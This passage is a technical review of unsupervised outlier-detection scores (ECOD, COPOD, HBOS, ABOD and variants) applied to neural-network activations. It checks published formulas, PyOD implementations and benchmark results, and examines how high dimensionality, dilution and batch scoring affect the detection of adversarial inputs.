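In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues define ECOD (empirical-cumulative-distribution-based outlier detection) with the same formula as COPOD. The score is the largest of a left sum, a right sum and a skewness-corrected sum. But they justify it differently, without copulas, by assuming from the start that the features are independent. They call this a "strong structural assumption" and make it because estimates of a joint distribution converge more slowly as the number of dimensions grows.

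The experiments add little evidence. They use the same 30 datasets and 60/40 split as the 2020 paper, and the averages for the four versions of the score match that paper's when truncated to three digits. The reported win over 11 detectors is therefore largely the earlier comparison with a few detectors replaced, and it should not count as independent confirmation.

The 2022 paper also argues that, with d units, trying all 2ᵈ combinations of left and right tails is impractical. Under independence, however, the score is a sum over units, so choosing the larger term for each unit gives the largest total with only d comparisons. The Python library PyOD uses this shortcut in its version of ECOD.

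### The versions in PyOD

PyOD's formulas differ from those in the papers, although two of the papers' authors, Li and Zhao, wrote the code. For COPOD, *Source code for pyod.models.copod* computes two candidates for each unit, the term chosen by skewness and the average of the left and right terms. It keeps the larger candidate for each unit and then sums over the units, whereas the published formula sums first and then takes the maximum. For ECOD, *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)* takes the larger of the left and right terms for each unit, so skewness matters only when it is exactly zero.

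The table applies these formulas to the two correlated units, assuming that both have slightly positive sample skewness.

| Score | Outlier (1.5, −1.5) | Ordinary input (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.49 | 1.52 |
| HBOS | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| COPOD and ECOD, as published | 2.78 | 5.41 |
| COPOD in PyOD | 4.09 | 5.41 |
| ECOD in PyOD | 5.41 | 5.41 |

With other skewness signs, PyOD's COPOD can rank the outlier higher. If the first unit has positive skewness and the second negative, the outlier scores 5.41 and the ordinary input 4.09. But this happens by chance, because the equally abnormal input (−1.5, 1.5) then scores 2.78, the lowest of all four combinations of 1.5 and −1.5. Experimenters who use PyOD should report it, since their results come from a formula that can rank inputs differently from the published one.

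A second difference matters more for a detector in use. The published formula gives no finite score to a value beyond the range of the reference set, because the tail share is zero. PyOD avoids this by adding the new inputs to the reference set and recomputing all the tail shares and the skewness from the combined data. This keeps every term finite, but an input's score then depends on the other inputs in the same batch.

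Suppose the reference set has 10,000 inputs, and an attack pushes one unit's activation above its highest reference value. If the user scores this input alone, its right-tail share is 1/10,001 and its right-tail term is 9.21. If the user scores it in a batch with 499 similar attacks that also exceed the reference maximum, the least extreme of the 500 has a share of 500/10,500 and a term of 3.04, and their average term is about 4.04. PyOD's joint scoring therefore partly undoes the protection that a clean reference set provides. A large batch can also change the sign of a unit's skewness, which changes the tail COPOD uses for that unit.

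Scoring inputs one at a time removes the effect of the batch, but PyOD then repeats the calculation over the whole reference set for every input. For a layer with 2,048 units and 10,000 reference inputs, each calculation processes about 20 million values. A better implementation would sort each unit's reference values once and look up the rank of each new value, which takes about 14 comparisons per unit. Adding one to both the tail count and the size of the reference set would keep the tail share above zero. The skewness could also stay fixed. This version would need to store all the sorted values, about a thousand times as many numbers as HBOS's ten-bin histograms.

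### What modelling the dependence costs

Sklar's theorem also shows what a score needs in order to catch the outlier (1.5, −1.5). If the marginal distributions have densities f₁, …, f_d, the joint density is their product multiplied by a copula density c. The negative log-likelihood of an activation vector is then

−ln f(a) = −ln f₁(a₁) − … − ln f_d(a_d) − ln c(F₁(a₁), …, F_d(a_d)).

HBOS estimates every term except the last, up to a constant. For the two correlated units, the last term is 41.6 for the outlier and −2.3 for the ordinary input. Adding this term would turn the tie in HBOS into a difference of almost 44.

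Anomalies that only the last term can reveal also occur in practice. Pearson and colleagues studied four water-level sensors in an Italian sewer network. The sensors normally follow the same daily pattern. One became faulty, and its readings stayed within the usual range but no longer matched the others. The detector gave only the correct label to 273 of 335 faulty recordings, only the wrong label to 32, and both labels to 30. Of the 256 normal recordings, 191 got only the correct label. The method used labelled anomalies to fit the model and set its thresholds, so it had more information than a detector built from normal inputs alone.

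*Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) creates such anomalies by estimating the distribution of each feature from real data and then drawing the features independently. Every value is plausible on its own, but the combinations no longer follow the dependence between features in the real data.

Both works use vine copulas, which build a joint copula out of many two-variable copulas. The first layer of a vine links neighbouring variables, and later layers link variables further apart, after accounting for the ones in between. For three variables, the vine needs one copula for variables 1 and 2, one for 2 and 3, and one for 1 and 3 given 2. A full vine has one copula for every pair of units, so a network layer of 512 units needs 130,816 copulas.

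Fitting a copula to each pair also takes far more computation than building one of Islam's two-dimensional histograms. Pearson and colleagues try six families of copulas for every pair and fit each with 250 rounds of optimization. For 512 units, a single pass would require almost 785,000 fits, and their search keeps up to eight candidate vines at a time. The fits in later layers depend on the results of earlier ones, so early errors can spread. Pearson and colleagues' two test datasets have only five and four variables. The synthetic-data benchmark had to leave out some high-dimensional datasets because its vines required too much computation.

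Modeling only selected pairs takes less computation. In *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data*, Horváth, Kovács and colleagues (2019) first measure how much information each pair of variables shares. They then connect all the variables in a tree that keeps as much of this shared information as possible, and fit a two-variable copula to each link. A tree has only d − 1 links, so 512 units need 511 copulas instead of the 130,816 needed to model every pair. Finding the tree still requires comparing all pairs, but only once.

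The saving comes from a further assumption that two units with no direct link are independent once the value of any unit on the path between them is known. The score can therefore miss an attack that breaks only a relation outside the tree. Mahalanobis distance covers linear relations between all pairs with a single covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 units and requires no choice of copula family.

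## How does the angle-based score work?

Unlike HBOS and COPOD, ABOD scores the whole activation vector at once, using the directions from it to the reference vectors. The angles between these directions vary widely for a point in the middle of the data, which has other points on all sides, but are small and similar for a point far outside, which has nearly all the data in one direction. Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek (2008) proposed the variance of these angles as an outlier score in *Angle-Based Outlier Detection in High-dimensional Data*, because they expected a large number of dimensions to affect angles less than distances.

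### The angle-based outlier factor

Let A be the new point, B and C two reference points, and AB and AC the vectors from A to them. For each pair, the method computes

q(B, C) = ⟨AB, AC⟩ / (‖AB‖² · ‖AC‖²),

where ⟨AB, AC⟩ is the inner product. Since the inner product equals ‖AB‖ · ‖AC‖ · cos θ, with θ the angle at A, q is the cosine of the angle divided by both distances. The angle-based outlier factor (ABOF) is the weighted variance of q over all pairs, with weight w = 1/(‖AB‖ · ‖AC‖):

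ABOF(A) = Σ w q² / Σ w − (Σ w q / Σ w)².

A low score marks an outlier, the reverse of HBOS and COPOD. A detector must therefore flag inputs that score below a threshold, or negate the score first.

This example compares a new point at the origin with one at (5, 0), using the four reference points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table gives q for each pair.

| Pair of reference points | q from the origin | q from (5, 0) |
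|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.042 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.048 |
| (1, 0) and (0, −1) | 0 | 0.048 |
| (−1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.032 |
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 0 | 0.032 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1 | 0.036 |
| Unweighted variance | 0.22 | 0.00005 |

The weights hardly matter here. At the origin they are all equal, and at (5, 0) the weighted variance is also about 0.00005.

Kriegel and colleagues print the formula with (w q)² instead of w q² in the first sum. The result is not a variance, since it can be negative (about −0.0016 at (5, 0)). An implementation based on the paper should use the ordinary weighted variance instead.

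Distances enter the formula twice, through q and through the weights. Their influence can be large, although Kriegel and colleagues describe it as minor. The variance of the plain cosines at (5, 0) is about 0.0006, so dividing by the distances makes the result about twelve times smaller. Doubling every distance without changing the angles divides the ABOF by 16. Some versions of ABOD omit the distances. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) describes the score as the variance of the angles alone, so two papers reporting "ABOD" results may have used different formulas.

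Because the score uses whole vectors, it can detect inputs that break the usual relation between units. Suppose two units always rise and fall together, with reference points (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The unweighted variance is 0.51 for the ordinary input (1.5, 1.5) and 0.003 for the outlier (1.5, −1.5). In the similar example with a correlation of 0.95, HBOS gave these two inputs the same score and COPOD ranked them in the wrong order.

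Using whole vectors also has drawbacks. A unit with a large range dominates both the distances and the angles, so the activations need to be standardized first. If a new vector is identical to a reference vector, the distance between them is zero and the formula is undefined, so the software needs a rule for duplicates.

### The cubic cost and ways to reduce it

Scoring each of n records against all pairs of the others takes time proportional to n³. Kriegel and colleagues' run on 5,000 records took more than eight hours, and their run on 10,000 had not finished after 24 hours. Scoring a new input against a fixed set of n reference vectors uses only about n²/2 pairs, but that is still 50 million pairs for 10,000 vectors.

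The score can be computed exactly without listing the pairs. If u = AB/‖AB‖² for each reference point B, then q is the inner product of two such vectors, and the sum of q over all ordered pairs is ‖Σu‖² − Σ‖u‖². The sum of q² is the sum of the squared entries of the d × d matrix Σuuᵀ, minus Σ‖u‖⁴. The weights only rescale each u. For 512 units and 10,000 reference vectors, this method takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, compared with 26 billion for listing the pairs and about 5 million for nearest-neighbour distance.

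FastABOD, the first shortcut by Kriegel and colleagues, uses only pairs among the k nearest neighbours of A. These pairs have the largest weights, and with k = 100 there are only 4,950 of them. According to the documentation of *ELKI* (2019), a data-analysis library, k must be at least 3, because two neighbours form a single angle, whose variance is always zero. FastABOD no longer considers the whole dataset, and it depends on nearest neighbours, which ABOD was meant to avoid. According to Bispo Junior and Cordeiro in *Fast and Scalable Outlier Detection with Metric Access Methods*, it can fail when an outlier's few nearest neighbours lie in many directions while the rest of the data lie in one direction.

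The loss seems to grow with the number of variables. In *Mapping geochemical anomalies using angle-based outlier detection approach*, Shahrestani and Sanislav searched for mineral deposits and found that ABOD and FastABOD performed more alike with 9 variables than with 32.

LB-ABOD, the second shortcut, avoids this loss for the strongest outliers. It computes values only for pairs among the k nearest neighbours and gives all other pairs the values that minimise the variance, which produces a lower bound on the ABOF. It then computes exact scores from the lowest bound up and stops when no remaining record can be among the top l outliers. On 5,000 records, this found the top 100 outliers up to 120 times faster than plain ABOD. The speed depends on k, however, and with 80 neighbours on 1,000 records, the bound was so loose that the method had to compute every exact score.

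LB-ABOD does not compute exact scores for the remaining records, but a detector may not need them. If the lower bound on an input's score is already above the alarm threshold, the input cannot be an outlier by this score.

Pham and Pagh (2012), in *A Near-linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Angle-based Outlier Detection in High-dimensional Data*, reduced the time for scoring a whole dataset from cubic to nearly linear in n. Their algorithm, FastVOA, ignores distances and estimates the variance of the angles alone. Phạm (2014), in *On the Power of Randomization in Big Data Analytics*, describes it as combining random hyperplanes with sketches, which are compact random summaries of data. A random hyperplane through A separates B from C with probability θ/π. If L reference points lie on one side and R on the other, the hyperplane separates L · R pairs. Averaging this count over many hyperplanes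 estimates the mean angle without examining any pair. The variance also requires the mean squared angle, which the sketches estimate.

L1-depth, a statistical measure that researchers proposed as an angle-based score in 2018, is even simpler. It averages the unit vectors from A to each reference point and subtracts the length of the average from 1. In the four-point example, the depth is 1 at the origin and about 0.01 at (5, 0). As before, a low value marks an outlier. The squared length of the average depends only on the mean cosine over all pairs, so L1-depth uses neither the distances nor the variance. But scoring a new input takes only about n · d multiplications, as many as nearest-neighbour distance.

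### The original experiments

Kriegel and colleagues tested ABOD mainly on artificial data with 25, 50 and 100 dimensions. They drew the normal points from a mixture of five Gaussians and added ten outliers spread uniformly over the data space. Their only baseline was the local outlier factor. FastABOD used a tenth of the data as neighbours. The table shows how ABOD ranked the ten outliers.

| Dimensions | 1,000 points | 5,000 points |
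|---|---|---|
| 25 | Best of the three methods, but some outliers ranked low | About the same as the other two |
| 50 | All ten within the top 11 | The first five perfect, then some normal points mixed in |
| 100 | All ten first | All ten first |

The local outlier factor did much worse at 50 and 100 dimensions. FastABOD was inconsistent. With 100 dimensions, it ranked only one normal point ahead of the last outlier in the larger dataset, but in the smaller one it did worse than even the local outlier factor when it had to find most of the outliers.

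These results are not comparable across dimensions, so they do not show that ABOD improves with dimension. Kriegel and colleagues generated each dataset independently, and they warn that the difficulty varied at random. Each dataset also had only ten outliers. The comparison did not include nearest-neighbour distance, which might have found these outliers easily because they were scattered uniformly. Adversarial inputs, unlike these outliers, have no reason to land at random places in the data space.

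The two tests on real data had no labelled outliers. The first described the outlines of objects in 8,674 photographs, using 200 numbers per outline. ABOD and the local outlier factor chose the same three menorahs as the strangest shapes, but ABOD ranked more menorahs next, while the local outlier factor ranked dollar bills and sunflowers. The second test, on a small dataset of animals, showed how to explain why a point was flagged by subtracting the outlier from its most similar neighbour. A scorpion, for example, differed from a termite in having venom, a tail, and eight legs instead of six. For activations, the same subtraction would give one difference per unit, but it would not show how much each unit lowered the score.

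### Points between clusters

ABOD assumes that the normal data form one cluster. If they form two, a point in the gap between them has data on both sides, so its angles vary as widely as those of a normal point. This matters for classifiers because their activations may form one cluster per class.

Another example uses two copies of the four-point cross from the first example, centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0). The two new points to compare are one at the origin, in the gap between the crosses, and one at the centre of the right-hand cross.

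| Score (low = outlier) | In the gap | Centre of a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the cosines | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Variance of q | 0.0001 | 0.067 |
| L1-depth | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The point in the gap looks more normal than the centre of a cluster when the score uses only angles, and L1-depth gives the gap point the highest possible value. Only the version that also uses distances ranks the two correctly, because the gap point is about ten times farther from its nearest reference points than the cluster centre is. Distances help less when the clusters are closer together, or when distances become nearly equal in high dimensions.

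*Localized angle-based unsupervised outlier detection* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this failure on artificial data and proposed a local version, LABOD. It replaces the full set of reference points with an influence set, which contains A's k nearest neighbours and its reverse neighbours (the points that have A among their own k nearest). LABOD then takes the variance of the cosines between the direction from A to the set's mean and the direction from A to each member. This requires one angle per member instead of one per pair, and it uses distances only to choose the set.

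| AUROC | ABOD | FastABOD | LABOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian cluster | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Two overlapping clusters | 0.918 | 0.954 | 0.973 |
| Two separate clusters | 0.725 | 0.945 | 0.968 |

On the separate clusters, most of the gain comes from using nearest neighbours. FastABOD raises the AUROC by 0.220, and LABOD adds another 0.023. A point in the gap between clusters is usually a little closer to one of them, so its nearest neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction. ABOD also failed in versions of this test with 5 to 100 dimensions.

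Zheng and colleagues reproduce the ABOF formula with the misplaced weight. If their code uses that formula, the error may explain some of ABOD's poor result. They also report the best AUROC over several values of k, which favours FastABOD and LABOD because plain ABOD has no k to tune.

The results on real data are less uniform. LABOD scored higher than FastABOD on all six benchmark datasets. On one of them, a set of heart measurements with 259 features, LABOD reached 0.932, FastABOD 0.779 and ABOD 0.750. But ABOD scored higher than LABOD on two others, with 0.923 to 0.821 on space shuttle data and 1.000 to 0.822 on a heart-disease dataset. The perfect score is surprising because 120 of the 270 records in that dataset count as outliers, and it would need replication.

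Using LABOD as a detector requires one extra preparation step, which is to store each reference vector's distance to its own k-th neighbour. That vector is a reverse neighbour of a new input if the input lies within the stored distance. The builder must also check whether high or low variance marks an outlier, because Zheng and colleagues argue that outliers have a low variance, but their algorithm lists the highest variances first.

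### Outliers that hide one another

If the data contain a group of similar outliers, each has others nearby in several directions, which raises its variance. In the four-point example, adding two more outliers at (5, 1) and (5, −1) raises the unweighted variance at (5, 0) from 0.00005 to 0.065 and lowers the variance at the origin to 0.13. The outlier's variance is now half the origin's instead of thousands of times smaller, so it stands out much less. As with the other scores, a clean reference set prevents this.

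Grouping may explain a striking result in the comparison by Bispo Junior and Cordeiro, who scored eight labelled datasets without a clean reference set. For a dataset with 97 labelled outliers, they took the 97 records that a method ranked as most unusual and calculated the share that were labelled outliers. They also proposed a faster version, MetricABOD, which arranges the data in a tree and computes angles only between about 100 representative points. ABOD exceeded the 24-hour limit on the two largest datasets, so the table covers only the other six, with averages recalculated for those six.

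| Dataset | Features | ABOD | LB-ABOD | FastABOD | FastVOA | MetricABOD | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 6 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fetal heart rate | 21 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Satellite images | 36 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
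| Musk molecules | 166 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

On the musk data, which have by far the most features, ABOD found 7% of the outliers and nearest-neighbour distance found all of them. Bispo Junior and Cordeiro suspect that 166 dimensions were too many even for angles. Another possible explanation is that the 97 outliers form a tight group. ABOD could then miss them because it uses every pair of points, including pairs within the group. Nearest-neighbour distance could still detect them, because k was set to 194, twice the number of outliers, so each outlier's kth neighbour was outside the group. The success of MetricABOD fits this explanation, because only a few of its 100 representatives would come from a tight group. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

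FastABOD did about as well as ABOD on the three datasets with fewer than ten features and worse on the other three, especially the satellite images. LB-ABOD should find the same top outliers as ABOD, so its much lower result on the mammography data is probably due to a difference in implementation. Bispo Junior and Cordeiro report that MetricABOD was on average 26% more accurate than the best existing method, but that advantage comes from the two largest datasets. On the six datasets in the table, nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than MetricABOD, although choosing its k required knowing the number of outliers.

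## What does high dimensionality do to each score?

In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) separate several problems that researchers often blame on a single "curse of dimensionality". These include distances that become nearly equal (concentration) and irrelevant attributes that hide the relevant ones. Their tutorial of the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, adds hubness, in which a few points become neighbours of very many others.

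### Concentration

If the d units are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d independent terms. It averages 2d, but its standard deviation grows only with √d. The distance itself averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9 for two units, and 64 with a standard deviation of 1 for 2,048 units. Of 10,000 reference vectors with 2,048 units, the nearest to a typical input is about 61 away and the farthest about 67.

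Some outliers are still easy to find in high dimensions. An input that lies two standard deviations from the mean in all 2,048 units is at a distance of about 101 from the reference vectors, well outside the normal range. The same deviation in a single unit would be unremarkable, since 4.6% of normal inputs lie at least that far out. Zimek and colleagues placed such an outlier among 100,000 random points and varied the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,000. They conclude that concentration by itself is not the main problem, and that extra dimensions make an outlier easier to find if it deviates in all of them.

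Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, defines an outlier score as concentrating if, as the number of independent units grows, the score of a random input becomes almost certain to fall within any chosen percentage of one fixed reference score. Angiulli proves this for the distance to the k-th neighbour, the average distance to k neighbours and the local outlier factor. For ABOD and isolation forests, the paper gives only measurements, on 1,000 random points with up to 10,000 dimensions. The mean and standard deviation of ABOD's score both fell by orders of magnitude, and the standard deviation fell faster. For the isolation forest, the ratio of standard deviation to mean fell from 0.103 in one dimension to 0.018 in 10,000.

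Angiulli does not analyse HBOS, and COPOD appeared a year after that analysis. But the definition of concentration also applies to sums. A one-tail COPOD sum over d independent units has mean d and standard deviation √d. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1/√d, or 2.2% for 2,048 units, so COPOD also concentrates.

A score can concentrate and still rank inputs correctly. Angiulli's own score, the concentration-free outlier factor (CFOF), measures how large neighbourhoods must become, as a fraction of the dataset, before the input is in the neighbourhoods of a fixed share of all points. With 10,000 points, 2,048 normally distributed units and a share of 1%, Angiulli's formula gives a CFOF of 0.03 for an input at an average squared distance from the mean and 0.43 for one whose squared distance is three standard deviations above average. The distance to the 100th neighbour rises only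 from 62.0 to 63.4 for the same two inputs. Yet both scores increase with distance from the mean in this setting, so they rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC.

Small differences between scores make it hard to guess a threshold, and Zimek and colleagues warn that choosing one may be virtually impossible. A detector with held-out normal inputs can instead use a quantile of their scores, which works equally well whether scores differ by 2% or by a factor of 15.

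Angiulli's accuracy tests are consistent with this distinction. On artificial data with two clusters of different density, the local outlier factor had a mean AUROC of 0.972 with 10 dimensions and 0.978 with 10,000, although its scores provably concentrate. The isolation forest did deteriorate on a single normally distributed cluster, where its best AUROC fell from 0.979 with 10 dimensions to 0.578 with 10,000. This is probably because 100 trees with about eight cuts each use at most about 800 dimensions to score any one input, so most of the 10,000 have no influence on its score.

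### Hubness

Each point is among the k nearest neighbours of some number of other points. This count averages k in any number of dimensions, but in high dimensions it varies widely from point to point. Points near the mean are slightly closer to everything than other points are, and when all distances are nearly equal, this small difference makes them near neighbours of very many points.

Angiulli gives a formula for the expected number of nearest-neighbour lists a point appears on. For 10,000 points, k = 50 and many independent, normally distributed units, a point at an average squared distance from the mean appears on only 8 lists. A point three standard deviations closer appears on about 1,500, and a point one standard deviation farther out appears on 0.6. About 16% of normal points lie even farther out, so appearing on no lists is weak evidence that an input is abnormal. Zimek and colleagues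 caution that high-dimensional data may have no hubs and that low-dimensional data sometimes have them.

HBOS and COPOD use no neighbours, so hubness does not affect them. Plain ABOD uses all pairs of reference vectors, so hubness barely affects it either. FastABOD uses only the nearest neighbours, so hubness makes it compare most new inputs with the same few central vectors. The local variant by Zheng and colleagues also includes reverse neighbours, but many normal inputs would have none, so it would compute their angles from the ordinary neighbours alone.

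### Irrelevant dimensions

An attack may change some units strongly and leave the rest alone. The unaffected units then add only noise to the score. Zimek and colleagues demonstrated this effect in data with 100 dimensions. They placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in some dimensions and drew its other values at random, like those of a normal point. They concluded that irrelevant attributes can mask an outlier.

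For normal points in 100 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Each relevant dimension contributes 4 on average instead of 1, so 20 relevant dimensions raise the total by 60, or 4.2 standard deviations. In a layer with 2,048 units, the standard deviation is 64, so the same 20 dimensions raise the total by only 0.9 standard deviations.

Monitoring the most extreme unit instead of a total avoids this loss but makes the cut-off hard to set. A normally distributed value lies within three standard deviations of its mean 99.73% of the time. Zimek and colleagues calculate that the share of normal points with every value in that range is 97% for 10 independent dimensions, 76% for 100 and 6.7% for 1,000. For 2,048 it is 0.4%, so a rule that flags any value outside the range would flag nearly every normal input. Limiting false alarms to 5% requires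 a cut-off of about 4.2 standard deviations, which any given unit exceeds about once in 40,000 normal inputs. A reference set of 10,000 is too small to locate that cut-off without assuming a shape for the tail.

The builder also can't simply discard the irrelevant units, because different attacks may affect different ones. Searching for the units that make an input look most unusual doesn't help either, because almost any normal input looks unusual on some set of units. *Outlier Detection in High Dimensional Data* (Kamalov and Leung, 2019) reduces the data to the few principal components with the largest variance and estimates the density there. This lowers the noise, but it misses any attack that moves the activation vector only along the discarded components. Zimek and colleagues expect a single reduction of this kind to fail when different outliers stand out in different attributes.

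### Dilution in HBOS and COPOD

The same arithmetic applies to scores that add up one term per unit. With 2,048 independent units, a one-tail COPOD sum has mean 2,048 and standard deviation 45. If the reference set has 10,000 inputs, the smallest measurable tail share is 1/10,000, so the largest term is ln 10,000, or 9.2. Raising one unit's term from its average of 1 to this limit adds 8.2 to the sum, or 0.18 standard deviations. For an attack that affects only that unit, the score's AUROC would be about 0.55. About nine units would have to reach the limit at once to raise an average input to the threshold for 5% false alarms.

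A larger reference set hardly helps, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of reference inputs. With a million reference inputs, the limit is 13.8, and one extreme unit moves the sum by 0.28 standard deviations.

HBOS dilutes a single extreme value in much the same way. With fine bins and normally distributed units, a value z standard deviations from the mean adds about z²/2 to the score. The sum over 2,048 independent units has mean 1,024 and standard deviation 32. A unit four standard deviations from its mean adds 8 instead of the average 0.5, which raises the sum by 0.23 standard deviations.

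A small change in every unit can have a much larger effect. If an attack raises each COPOD term by 0.1 on average, the sum rises by 205, or 4.5 standard deviations, and detection is almost perfect. If the units are normally distributed, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations per unit produces this increase, and that shift is far too small to notice in any single unit.

This result depends heavily on the terms being independent. If every pair of terms has correlation r, the variance of the sum is d(1 + (d − 1)r) instead of d. A correlation of just 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 45 to 460, so the same attack moves the sum by only 0.45 standard deviations. The table shows how the effects, in standard deviations of a one-tail sum, change with the number of units.

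| Units | One unit at its limit, independent units | Every term up by 0.1, independent units | Every term up by 0.1, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 512 | 0.36 | 2.26 | 0.44 |
| 2,048 | 0.18 | 4.53 | 0.45 |

In the last column, adding units soon stops helping because the effect can never exceed 0.1/√0.05, or 0.447. Modelling the correlation would not recover the lost signal in this case, because the attack moves all the terms together, as normal variation between inputs does.

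The direction of the change also matters. If an attack raises half of the units and lowers the other half by the same small amount, the changes cancel in a one-tail sum. COPOD's skewness-corrected sum can still respond, but only if the units mostly move towards their longer tails. HBOS responds equally to changes in either direction when the units are symmetric, but it responds only weakly to small changes. A shift of 0.11 standard deviations in all 2,048 independent units raises the HBOS sum by about 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for a one-tail COPOD sum when every shift is towards the tail being summed.

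Li and colleagues call COPOD "an ideal choice for high dimensional datasets". Their scaling test used random data and measured only computing time, so it supports the claim only for speed. With 10,000 records, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features made the run take about ten times as long. The logarithm in their formula solves a numerical problem but does not reduce dilution.

Sums also grow with the size of the layer, so large layers would dominate a detector that simply adds scores across layers. A layer with 2,048 units has a COPOD score about four times that of a layer with 512. Zimek and colleagues warn of a similar bias when distances come from spaces of different dimension. Subtracting each layer's mean score on normal inputs and dividing by the standard deviation puts the layers on the same scale.

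### Angles concentrate too

Kriegel and colleagues expected angles to hold up better than distances in high dimensions, but distances determine angles. By the law of cosines, the angle θ at A between two reference points B and C satisfies

cos θ = (‖AB‖² + ‖AC‖² − ‖BC‖²) / (2 ‖AB‖ ‖AC‖).

If all three distances are nearly equal, the triangle is nearly equilateral and the angle is close to 60 degrees. The full set of distances determines the angles, so angles add no information, although a score based on angles may use the same information differently.

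The limit is easy to derive when the reference vectors follow a normal distribution with variance s² in every unit and no correlation. Put the centre of the data at the origin and the new input A at distance a from it. The inner product of AB and AC is

(B − A) · (C − A) = a² − A · B − A · C + B · C.

The last three terms average zero, so the inner product averages a². Their combined standard deviation is √(2a²s² + ds⁴). The squared length of AB averages a² + ds², and so does that of AC. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

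cos θ → a² / (a² + ds²).

For a typical normal input, a² is close to ds², so the limit is 1/2. If a²/(ds²) stays fixed as d grows, the inner product grows in proportion to d while its standard deviation grows only with √d, so the cosine varies less around its limit. A first-order approximation that includes the variation in the lengths gives these values for 2,048 units.

| Position of the new input | Limit of the cosine | Angle | Standard deviation of the cosine |
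|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 0 | 90° | 0.022 |
| Typical normal input | 0.5 | 60° | 0.015 |
| Two standard deviations out in every unit | 0.8 | 37° | 0.006 |

All of these standard deviations shrink as 1/√d, but their ratios stay the same. In any high dimension, the variance of the cosine is about 5.6 times smaller for the outlier in the last row than for a typical input. ABOD can therefore still find this outlier, and so can a distance score.

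For such data, however, ABOD offers no advantage over distances. The data look the same in every direction, so with a large reference set the ABOD score depends only on an input's distance from the centre. HBOS with fine bins is half the square of that distance, up to a constant, and the nearest-neighbour distance also increases with it. All three scores therefore rank inputs in essentially the same order, and each would have an AUROC of about 0.61 against the shift of 0.11 standard deviations in every unit. ABOD can differ from distance scores only when the data have more structure, such as correlations or clusters.

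ABOD's score shrinks faster than the variance of the angles because the formula also divides by distances. For a typical input and s = 1, the score is roughly 1/(8d³), or about 10⁻¹¹ with 2,048 units. An implementation should use double precision because the score is a small difference between much larger quantities.

The original ABOD experiments do not show that angle-based scores avoid the curse of dimensionality. The uniformly scattered outliers in those tests tend to deviate in many dimensions at once, so they should become easier to find as dimensions are added, according to Zimek and colleagues' argument. That may explain ABOD's perfect rankings at 100 dimensions, although the local outlier factor did worse on the same data. In Angiulli's two-cluster test, FastABOD did worse than the local outlier factor. FastABOD's mean AUROC was 0.760 at 10 dimensions and 0.745 at 10,000, while the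 local outlier factor's stayed above 0.97. FastABOD relies on nearest neighbours, so its result does not show how plain ABOD would have done.

### Why the number of units can mislead

The calculations above mostly assume independent units. If 2,048 units all depend linearly on the same five hidden variables, the activation vectors lie in a five-dimensional subspace, and their distances vary as much as distances in five dimensions do. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of variables that can represent it. Angiulli notes that results for independent units carry over to dependent ones if the intrinsic dimension replaces d.

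Real data rarely have a sharp limit of this kind, because some directions vary a lot and others only a little. For normally distributed data, an effective dimension follows from the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the principal components:

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The standard deviation of squared distances, divided by their mean, is √(2/D). If all variances are equal, D equals d. If 2,048 standardized units have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, D is about 335. If the terms of a one-tail COPOD sum have that same correlation, the sum varies, relative to its mean, as much as a sum of about 20 independent terms. Shared variation increases the relative spread of a one-tail sum more than that of a distance, because the sum adds up the terms in the direction where shared variation is largest.

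Angiulli measured concentration on six real datasets by dividing the standard deviation of the top 10% of scores by the median score. A small value means that the top scores differ little from one another relative to the median.

| Dataset | Attributes | Average neighbour distance | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (image patches) | 128 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
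| Isolet (speech) | 617 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| MNIST (digits) | 698 | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.009 |
| Sports (motion sensors) | 5,625 | 0.411 | 1.492 | 0.154 |
| Arcene (medical) | 10,000 | 0.169 | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| RNA-Seq (gene activity) | 20,531 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.011 |

The number of attributes predicts these values poorly. Neighbour distances vary about twice as much on the gene data as on the image patches, even though the gene data have 160 times as many attributes. The gene dataset has only 801 records, which can span at most 800 dimensions, so its intrinsic dimension is far below its 20,531 attributes. Heavy tails also slow the concentration of distances, and the sports data have the heaviest tails of the six datasets.

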